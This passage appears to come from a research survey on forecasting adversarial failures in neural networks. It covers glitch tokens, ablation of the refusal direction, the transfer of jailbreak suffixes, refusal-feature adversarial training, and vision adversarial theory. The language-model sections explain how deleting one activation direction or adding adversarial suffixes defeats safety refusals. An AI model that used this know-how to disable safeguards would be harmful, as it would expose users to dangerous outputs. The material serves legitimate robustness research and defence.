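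Some of a model's knowledge is not in any single neuron. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no neuron for the city and no clear combination of neurons for concepts such as "California" and "city". An analyst who reads neurons one at a time would have no reason to predict a failure that depends on such knowledge.

These methods are least informative about small pixel changes. The perturbation that made a network classify the panda as a gibbon looks like faint noise, not a recognisable object such as a baseball. Such a perturbation can shift many neurons slightly instead of strongly activating one, and those shifts can add up through interference between class directions. Carter and colleagues warn that their atlas shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs and does not help people think about new combinations.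 An attacker who controls every pixel can produce combinations that no photograph contains.

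## Measurements inside language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. An attacker typing text can only combine these tokens, whereas an attacker altering an image can set a pixel to almost any value. Each token has its own weights, so an analyst can look for weak tokens before anyone types them.

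### Tokens missing from the training data

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looked for vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data. People often call these glitch tokens because they can make a model produce garbled or invented text. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

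Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a procedure that repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces of text into longer ones. A string that one document repeats many times can get its own entry. In the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, Land and Bartolo traced several odd entries to single files, one of them a list of solutions to a word game. The procedure also keeps the fragments it merged to build longer entries, even if they rarely occur alone. If the model's own training data lacks one of these strings, the model never learns what the entry means.

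An unused entry is recognisable from the weights. A model stores a row of numbers for each token in its input matrix, which turns tokens into activations. A training step changes a token's row only if the token appears in that step's text, except for weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. After $T$ steps, the row of an unused token $i$ is

$$E_i(T) = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T E_i(0),$$

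where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If each step removes one part in 20,000, the row keeps less than 1% of its original length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the row stays at its initial length, which is usually small as well.

A separate output matrix computes each token's score as the next word, and here every row changes at every step. Let $h$ be the final activations and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to token $i$. Under plain gradient descent, the row of a wrong token changes by $-\eta\,p_i h$. A token that occurs in the training text is sometimes the right answer, which moves its row towards $h$. An unused token is always wrong, so its row only moves away, and all the unused rows end up pointing in about the same direction. Land and Bartolo average some rows that they know to be unused and call the result $u$. They then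 compute

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\|E_i\|\,\|u\|},$$

which is close to zero for other unused tokens. They use this measure for models with a single matrix for input and output, and the length of the input row for the rest.

The forecast was tested on the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained, excluding those that ordinary text cannot produce or that do not form complete characters. The model was prompted to repeat each token, which it would very likely do if the token were ordinary. A token counted as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

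The same test, run on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo, a model with public training data, confirmed 191. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens selected from the weights, whereas a random choice of 993 would have contained about four. The indicators also correlated with how often each token occurred in the training data, even among common tokens.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
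|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | 999 | 67 | 6.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 15.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 21.9% |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 | 61.8% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 82.6% |

Because the cut-off is always 2%, a model with few under-trained tokens will have a low share even if the indicator works. GPT-NeoX has very few under-trained tokens, probably because its developers built the vocabulary from the same data they used to train the model. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different data, and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. Most of the tokens tested in Qwen failed, so more under-trained tokens probably lie beyond the cut-off.

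By the standard set out earlier, this is an advance prediction. It is made from the weights alone, identifies particular inputs and how the model will fail on them, and does far better than chance. Making it requires knowing how training affects the weights, but not how the model reasons. Which weights are useful also depends on the details of training. OLMo's first version was trained without weight decay, so the length of the input row was no use and the analyst had to rely on the output matrix.

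Predicting these failures from the weights mainly saves effort. The vocabulary is small enough to test every token, as Land and Bartolo did for OLMo, and using the weights to choose which tokens to test found 92% of the same failures with 2% of the prompting. Prediction is more valuable for models whose weights are secret. Land and Bartolo used open models with the same vocabulary to list suspect tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, though the paper gives no count. The paper also mentions that such tokens might help someone get past a model's safety training, but doesn't measure whether they do.

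### A direction for refusal

Most attacks on language models use whole sentences, and no one can test every sentence in the same way. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. The correct response is still to refuse, so a jailbreak is an adversarial example, though no perturbation budget limits how far the prompt can differ from the plain request.

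Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the feature that decides between refusing and answering. They worked on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of the model reads and adds to. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the answer begins. The candidate direction at a given layer and position is the difference between the two averages:

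$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} h(x).$$

Each layer and position gives one candidate direction. Arditi and colleagues tested all the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind. Their refusal direction is the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

The researchers then intervened on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. To remove the direction, they subtracted $\hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h)$ from the activations $h$ at every layer, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. The models, which had refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests, then answered many of them. Adding $r$ at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be dangerous. When the researchers permanently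 removed the direction, scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but accuracy on a test of common misconceptions dropped in every model.

These experiments support the prediction that anyone who can edit a model's activations or weights can disable refusal by deleting one direction. The researchers chose the direction because deleting it worked, but they tested it on requests they had not used to choose it. In two Llama 2 models, the effect depended heavily on whether the request followed the developer's standing instructions, known as a system prompt. On a set of 159 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction deleted gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without the system prompt and 22.6% of the time with it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Three Qwen models showed almost no such difference. An analyst could not have predicted from the direction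 alone which models the system prompt would protect.

Most attackers can only supply text, so the refusal direction helps predict their attacks only if successful prompts work by lowering the activation's projection onto it, $\hat r \cdot h$. Arditi and colleagues examined one adversarial suffix, a meaningless string found by a search algorithm that defeats refusal when added after a request. On Qwen 1.8B, the suffix reduced alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This analysis explains an attack that had already succeeded, and it covers only one suffix and one model.

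### Which suffixes work on other requests

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

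For each pair, they measured three quantities. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, $a$ the activations for the request alone and $a'$ the activations for the request with the suffix. The refusal connectivity, $a \cdot v$, measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. The suffix push, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, measures how much the suffix lowers that activation. The orthogonal shift is the length of the component of $a' - a$ perpendicular to $v$.

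They fitted a logistic regression of success on each quantity, adjusting for how weak or strong each request and suffix generally was. A coefficient of $\beta$ means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quantity multiplies the odds of success by $e^\beta$.

| Quantity, on its own | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | 0.31 (not significant) | −1.54 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
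| Suffix push | 2.59 | 2.87 | 3.56 | 1.28 |
| Orthogonal shift | 1.44 | 0.08 | 2.54 | 1.06 |

For Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by about 13, which would raise a suffix's chance of success from 5% to about 41%. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests had a much weaker effect, explaining less than 5% of the variation in every model.

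The push is the strongest predictor, but measuring it requires running the model on the finished suffix, and by then an analyst could let the model answer and see the result. Refusal connectivity is the only predictor that can be measured before a suffix exists, and on its own it predicted transfer in one of four models.

Connectivity looks like a better predictor when all three quantities enter the regression together. Higher connectivity then predicts a lower chance of success in three of the four models, and the push remains important in all four. With the suffix in place, the reading is the connectivity minus the push, so a request with high connectivity needs a larger push to reach the same final reading. This may explain the change, because the regression would give these signs if the final reading decided the outcome. The three quantities and their interactions account for 69% of the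 variation in Qwen, 59% in Llama 2 and about half in Vicuna, but only 19% in Llama 3.2.

All these figures describe attacks that the researchers had already run. They fitted the regressions to the full set of pairs and did not report how well a fitted model predicts new requests or new suffixes. They used only 100 requests for each model, so a forecast about a new request rests on much less evidence than the total of 990,000 pairs suggests. The quantities also leave out an obvious alternative predictor, the probability that the model gives to the opening words of a refusal, which the same run of the model would provide.

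Ball and colleagues made one falsifiable prediction. If connectivity protects a request, rewording the request to increase its connectivity should make suffixes less successful. They generated ten rewordings of each request and compared the change in connectivity with the change in success rate. The correlation had the expected sign but was only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so changes in connectivity accounted for about 1% and 3% of the variation in the change in success rate. They also changed the search algorithm to favour suffixes with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings but fell below 1.4% at the two strongest. The push seems to contribute to success, but a larger push does not guarantee it.

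Their results for transfer between models were mixed. When suffixes made on Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen, connectivity and push had much the same effects as they did within Qwen. When suffixes made on Qwen were tried on Llama 3.2, hardly any succeeded, and no quantity had a significant effect.

### Transfer between models

In toy networks, attacks transferred between two networks when their features were arranged at similar angles. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested a similar idea on 20 open language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

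They could not compare activations directly, because two models may have different numbers of dimensions. Instead, they ran each model on 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for every prompt, the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of neighbour pairs in the two models, their similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, each prompt has 60 shared neighbours out of 140 different ones, so $m$ is 0.43. Values above 0.5 were rare.

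Angell and colleagues tested each model on 10,329 prompts that combine 33 known jailbreak methods with 313 harmful requests. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model, and another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how useful and harmful they were. A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of its answers, and the prompt succeeds if any answer scores at least 0.5. For each pair of models, they used the AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on the other (the target). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

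No pair of very similar models had a low AUROC, but many dissimilar pairs had a high one. Similarity therefore appears sufficient but not necessary for this kind of transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, some of them within the same family. Angell and colleagues do not compare their measure with the simplest predictor, whether the same developer made both models.

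The similarity measure uses no harmful prompts, so an analyst could compute it before any attack. The published test was not entirely independent of attack results, because the researchers took activations from four-fifths of the way through each model after finding that this depth predicted transfer best. The strength score also requires attacks on the source model, though not on the target.

Angell and colleagues then tried to raise similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In three pairings of models from different families, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14. As predicted, jailbreaks then transferred better in all three pairings, both those from the fixed collection and new ones made on the imitating model. This is stronger evidence that similarity predicts transfer than that it causes it, because imitation changes a model's outputs as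 well as its activations. The timing also does not quite fit a causal explanation, since similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while the success of transferred attacks followed a different course. They suggest this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

A fairer test of such forecasts uses a model that was left out of the training data. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a classifier used a base model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version it had not been trained on. The reported accuracy was around 75% or higher for models derived from Llama 2 7B.

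### Training against the predicted weakness

If jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a model that can refuse without that direction should resist them, including jailbreaks not seen in training. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*.

They first examined four kinds of attack, which were suffixes found by following gradients, rewordings by another language model, prompts evolved by a genetic algorithm, and templates written by people. For each kind, they averaged the change in activations over the successful attacks. In all three models, this average change pointed partly against the refusal direction, far more than it did along a comparison direction computed from random groups of prompts. When the researchers reset the reading along the refusal direction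 to its usual value for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working. This second result is weaker evidence that the attacks worked by lowering the reading, because Arditi and colleagues had shown that a high reading makes models refuse even harmless requests. Resetting it might therefore stop an attack that worked in some other way.

The training method uses the explanation to build a defence. It periodically recomputes the refusal direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes that direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. The training data also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. After training, the model runs without anything removed from its activations.

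Yu and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with several kinds of adversarial training. One of these, continuous adversarial training, uses gradients to find the most damaging change to the token embeddings and does not use a refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four kinds of attack, and the percentage of requests that the model answered harmfully when the researchers directly removed the refusal direction.

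| Model and attack | Original model | Refusal training | Continuous adversarial training | Refusal-feature training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, four text attacks | 16.6 | 16.5 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral, four text attacks | 70.9 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 18.4 |
| Mistral, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma, four text attacks | 34.8 | 26.5 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
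| Gemma, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

As predicted, training the models to withstand the loss of one direction cut the success of text attacks by half to three-quarters, even though the training included no text attacks. This improvement did not come from indiscriminate refusal, since Llama 3 still answered 97.6% of harmless requests that merely sound risky, and Mistral answered 88.4%, down from 92.4% before the training.

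It is less clear that the gain from refusal-feature training depended on knowing the mechanism. Continuous adversarial training achieved most of the same protection against text attacks without a theory of refusal. On Llama 3, gradient-based suffixes succeeded 9.1% of the time against a related method that perturbs the residual stream, compared with 13.3% against refusal-feature training. The large advantage of refusal-feature training is against direct removal of the refusal direction, the attack simulated in its training. The study did not include models trained with a random direction removed, which would show how much the choice of direction matters.

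Knowing the direction makes training require much less compute. Refusal-feature training adds about half a forward pass to each training step, while continuous adversarial training needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes. The most compute-intensive alternative, which runs a suffix search during training, needs 2,566 forward passes.

The trained models had not seen the four kinds of attack before, but the researchers had used the same four to identify the mechanism, so a fifth kind would have been a stricter test. Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama 3, often leading it to answer in another language or in very colloquial English, which gives some idea of what a new kind of attack might exploit. Yu and colleagues think these failures happened because the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction are unlike such text, and they suggest using more varied instructions.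 An analyst could have used this explanation to forecast failures in advance, by measuring how well the direction separates harmful from harmless requests in each language and predicting failures where it separates them badly.

### Attribution graphs of jailbreaks

An attribution graph covers more of a model's computation than a single direction does. It records, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and how strongly. Attribution graphs also apply more broadly than the circuits described earlier, which researchers worked out for one narrow task at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, July 2026) used such graphs to compare jailbreak prompts with harmless ones.

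They studied Llama 2 7B with 30 pairs of prompts, each a harmless request and an attack. For both prompts in a pair, they built a graph from features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder and matched the features that the graphs had in common. They then computed four measures of difference. Three of them count features that match, weaken or newly appear. The fourth, path rerouting, follows the 20 strongest chains of influence in the harmless prompt's graph. If $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the links along a chain, the chain's strength is their product $A$, and its rerouting is

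$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{harmless}}|}{A_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

A chain with two links of strength 0.5 has $A = 0.25$. If the attack weakens one link to 0.1, $A$ falls to 0.05 and $R$ is 0.8.

Only four of the 30 attacks succeeded. A pair's average rerouting correlated with success at 0.461 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). None of the other three measures correlated significantly with success.

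Much of this correlation may reflect the wording of the attacks. The four successful prompts all led from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Wagle and colleagues count 11 such prompts, and the other 19 all failed. Membership in this group therefore correlates with success at 0.52, slightly higher than path rerouting does. The grouping relies partly on hindsight, because the researchers' keyword rules had put one of the successful prompts in a different group. With the original grouping, the correlation is 0.35.

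Among the 11 prompts, the four successes had rerouting values of 0.88 or more, and the seven failures had values of 0.67 or less. If rerouting were unrelated to success, the four successes would have the four highest values only once in 330 times. But the researchers found the group and the threshold after seeing the outcomes. Measuring rerouting also requires running the attack prompt through the model, so even a confirmed threshold would detect attacks rather than predict them.

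They tried to extend the analysis to 500 more pairs, in which the harmless prompt and the attack had unrelated topics. Of these attacks, 42 succeeded, but path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair because the two graphs shared almost no features, leaving no common chains to compare. The measure therefore requires the analyst to find a suitable harmless prompt to compare with each attack, since an attacker does not supply one.

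Wagle and colleagues tested one model and their interventions failed, although their abstract describes experiments on several models and interventions that improve robustness. For each of the four successful attacks, they switched off the three features that the attack had activated most, expecting the model to refuse again, but it did not in any case. They suggest that the attacks' effects were spread over many features, or that the most active features were not the ones that mattered. Their graphs also cover only the model's early layers, although their own analysis places part of the safety-related computation in later ones.

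## Predictors that need no mechanism

Building an attribution graph takes far more work than reading a model's output scores, so it is worth doing only if the graph predicts failures that easier methods miss. These easier methods variously use the training data, the input's dimension, the course of training, or the network's scores and gradients. Researchers have developed most of them on image classifiers.

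### Weaknesses in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the right answer but that a small change can reverse. Their "feature" is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network represents it as a direction. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

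$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0,$$

and robust if it stays useful when an attacker chooses the worst change $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature, in the sense that matters here, meets the first condition and fails the second.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, and a classifier's weakness can be calculated from the means and variances before training. Suppose, as an invented example, that every input has a shape score and a texture score, which vary independently. Shape averages $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. Texture averages $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Texture is more reliable because its averages are two standard deviations from zero, while those of shape are only one. The most accurate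 classifier weights each score by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 40 for texture. An input at $(1, 0.1)$ scores 5, and the shortest change that brings the score to zero has length $5/\sqrt{1^2 + 40^2} \approx 0.125$. Nearly all of that change is in texture. A classifier that used only shape would withstand any change shorter than 1 to the same input.

Photographs have no such formula, so Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they picked a target class, used 100 steps of PGD within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 to push the network towards that class, and relabelled the altered photograph as the target class. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as a cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs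 with correct labels.

In one version of the experiment, the target labels were chosen at random. In the other, each class took the label of the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". A network trained on the second version that learned from visible shapes would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

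| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Nine groups of ImageNet classes, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. With the shifted labels, the perturbations are the only link between the photographs and their new labels that helps on the real test, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. The version with random labels is slightly weaker evidence, because PGD may also move visible features slightly towards the target.

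If weaknesses come from the data, different networks trained on the same data should share them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the photographs with shifted labels. Attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred more often to the architectures that did better on the ordinary test after this training. Someone could use this to forecast transfer without attacking the second network, although five architectures are a small sample.

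But Ilyas and colleagues isolated the non-robust features by attacking a trained network, so their experiment doesn't let an analyst identify the weaknesses from the raw photographs alone. Before any attack, an analyst would know that CIFAR-10 probably contains such features, but not which pixels they involve.

They also tried to remove the weakness by changing the data. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training photograph, altered an unrelated picture until it produced nearly the same activations as the photograph in the network's last hidden layer. The new pictures should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. Ordinary training on them gave a robust accuracy of 21.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original photographs and 70.9% for adversarial training.

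Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, where a network trained on such pictures had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most successful attacks on the first network also affected other networks trained on the same pictures, which suggests that non-robust features had come back. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features depend on both the dataset and how the network processes the input.

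The superposition account in Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* leads to a similar objection. On that account, the same feature can be safe in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues' two three-class models represent the same features, and nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, yet on the same input one model fails after a much smaller change than the other.

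How much this matters depends on how much the data determine the geometry. In Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the overlaps between readout vectors varied little between training runs, so forecasts from the data and from the geometry would often agree. They would differ where the same data produce different geometries, as happened in the pretrained vision transformer and in toy networks with independent features.

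### Failures peculiar to one training run

Crawford and colleagues also measured how many attacks a data-based forecast could miss. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way from different random starting weights. Let $\tilde f$ be the average output of these four, $x$ the original photograph and $x'$ the attacked one. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho},$$

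where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\rho$ is its average value for pairs of ordinary photographs from the two classes involved. A value near 1 means that the attack changed the picture as much, for the other four networks, as replacing it with a photograph of the target class would. A value near 0 means that it fooled only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues call these last cases adversarial bugs.

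For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks at a budget of 1/255 had a value below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The errors that need the smallest changes are therefore often specific to one set of weights, so someone who knew only the dataset could not predict them.

Two further results support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial examples that did not transfer, then trained new networks on them with the target labels. These networks' accuracy on the ordinary test was only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with shifted ones. Randomly cropping, flipping, rotating and recolouring such examples restored the original answer about 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD examples.

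Still, the measure assumes that networks trained from different starting weights use the same features similarly. If they arrange those features at different angles, an attack could exploit real features through interference and still not transfer, and Crawford and colleagues would count it as a bug. Comparing how the five networks arrange their features would help to distinguish such attacks from bugs.

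### The number of dimensions

Some forecasts need even less information. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, asked how an attack's success depends on the number of dimensions the attacker can change. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the smallest change that reaches the boundary within a subspace $V$ is

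$$\min_{\delta \in V} \|\delta\|_p = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|U^{\top} w\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the axes of the subspace. If the attacker controls $d$ randomly chosen pixel values out of $n$, the denominator shrinks to roughly $(d/n)^{1/q}$ of its full size. The success rate should then depend on the budget and the dimension only through the single quantity

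$$\varepsilon\,\Big(\frac{d}{n}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The value of $q$ is 1 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget and 2 for an $\ell_2$ budget. An attacker who controls a tenth of the pixel values would need ten times the $\ell_\infty$ budget, or about 3.2 times the $\ell_2$ budget, to succeed as often as one who controls them all.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this with PGD on networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. After they rescaled the budgets by the formula, the success curves for subspaces of different dimensions were almost identical. An analyst could therefore measure one curve by attacking the whole input and use it to predict the success rate in any random subspace. Success dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The rule holds only partly for $\ell_1$ budgets, and it predicts the success rate over a whole test set but not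 which images the attack will succeed on.

The formula also provides a baseline for testing claims to have found the directions that matter. The modular-addition network described earlier uses about seven frequencies, which give 14 directions in the 113-dimensional input for one number. By the formula, an attack confined to 14 random directions would need about $\sqrt{113/14} \approx 2.8$ times the $\ell_2$ change of an unrestricted attack. Stevinson and colleagues' waves at the network's own frequencies needed about 1.3 times PGD's change. Knowing the frequencies therefore gave information that the number of dimensions did not, at least for the one sum they reported.

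### Perturbations computed before training

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, computed damaging changes without using the trained network at all. Their method relies on the neural tangent kernel,

$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the network's output on $x$. This kernel normally changes as the weights $\theta$ change. In the limit of infinitely wide layers and very small training steps, it stays constant, and the average output after full training has an exact formula:

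$$f(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

Here $X$ is the set of training inputs and $Y$ their labels, $+1$ or $-1$. The output is a weighted sum of the training labels. Its gradient with respect to $x$ gives the change

$$x' = x - y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method again, but the gradient comes from the architecture and the training data instead of learned weights.

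Tsilivis and Kempe tested the kernel's perturbations on wide two-layer networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 cars and planes. The kernel's gradients pointed in nearly the same directions as the networks' own throughout training. The perturbations lowered accuracy about as much as white-box attacks did, eventually to zero. This method meets the standard for an advance prediction unusually well, because it specifies the perturbation for each input before the network exists and without describing the network's features. Attacks computed from a second trained network of the same design would be a good comparison, since they also require no access to the first network's weights.

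The method works this well only for networks close to the limit the theory describes. Tsilivis and Kempe also trained deeper convolutional networks, in which the kernel changed substantially, especially early in training, so a kernel computed at the start would describe the finished network poorly. They call for more tests across architectures and datasets, and note that the kernel's derivatives take a lot of computation.

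They also separated robust from non-robust features by splitting the kernel's matrix of training inputs into eigenvectors, each of which contributes one feature to the output. In the networks they examined, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Theory implies that training fits these first and useful but fragile features later, so a network should gain accuracy and lose robustness as training goes on.

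### Training that stops too early

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, make nearly the opposite prediction. They treat images as lying close to a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of possible pixel values, varying a lot along the surface and very little away from it. If the classes overlap along the surface, the network has to separate them by the small differences away from it, and gradient descent learns those slowly.

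A linear model trained on squared error shows why. Each training step multiplies the error in its weight along a direction by $1 - \eta v$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v$ is the variance of the data in that direction. With $\eta = 0.5$, the error halves at every step if the variance is 1, but takes nearly 14,000 steps to halve if the variance is 0.0001. An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), relates the delay to the ratio between the two variances. Until the slow directions converge, the decision boundary can lie much closer to the images than necessary, even if the network already classifies them correctly.

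Haldar and colleagues prove results of this kind for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. In their experiments, longer training and second-order optimisers both made networks significantly more robust without adversarial training. Second-order optimisers adjust each step to the curvature of the loss, which reduces the delay. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, suppressed the gain.

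The two predictions about long training might both hold, but at different stages. A network could become more fragile when it starts to use small differences between images, and more robust once it has learned them well enough to place the boundary midway between the classes. Researchers could test this by measuring one network's robust accuracy from the first training steps to far beyond the usual stopping point. Both predictions are about how training affects overall robustness, not about which particular inputs are vulnerable.

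Geometry of this kind may also help to predict where adversarial training will work. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, estimate how many dimensions the activations really occupy in each layer. They use these estimates to explain the known result that adversarial training has helped vision models more than encoder-based language models. They also used them to derive a method that perturbs the layer with the lowest dimension. For encoder-based models, this made training more effective and cut computing time by 25–33%.

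### Scores and slopes

The cheapest forecast for a single input is the one introduced earlier, the score margin divided by the size of the gradient. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 7.1 and a rival 4.7, and the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of this gap add up to 300. The estimated smallest $\ell_\infty$ change is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{7.1 - 4.7}{300} = 0.008,$$

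or about 2/255. If a third class scores only 4.1 but the gradient of its gap adds up to 500, the estimate is $3.0/500 = 0.006$, so the attack will probably reach the third class first even though the other rival has the higher score.

This estimate assumes that the slope stays constant up to the boundary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a more cautious score, CLEVER, which uses the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around the input. If the gradient's size never exceeds $L$ in that ball, a change within the ball must be at least $(z_y - z_k)/L$ in size to close a gap of $z_y - z_k$. In the example, if the steepest slope towards the first rival were 600, a change would have to be at least 0.004 in size to produce that error.

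Finding the steepest slope exactly is hard, so the method samples points in the ball, computes the gradient's size at each, and uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum. Jones and colleagues used the same theory to forecast rare answers from language models. The samples may miss a steeper slope, which makes the score too high, so CLEVER estimates a safe distance but does not guarantee it.

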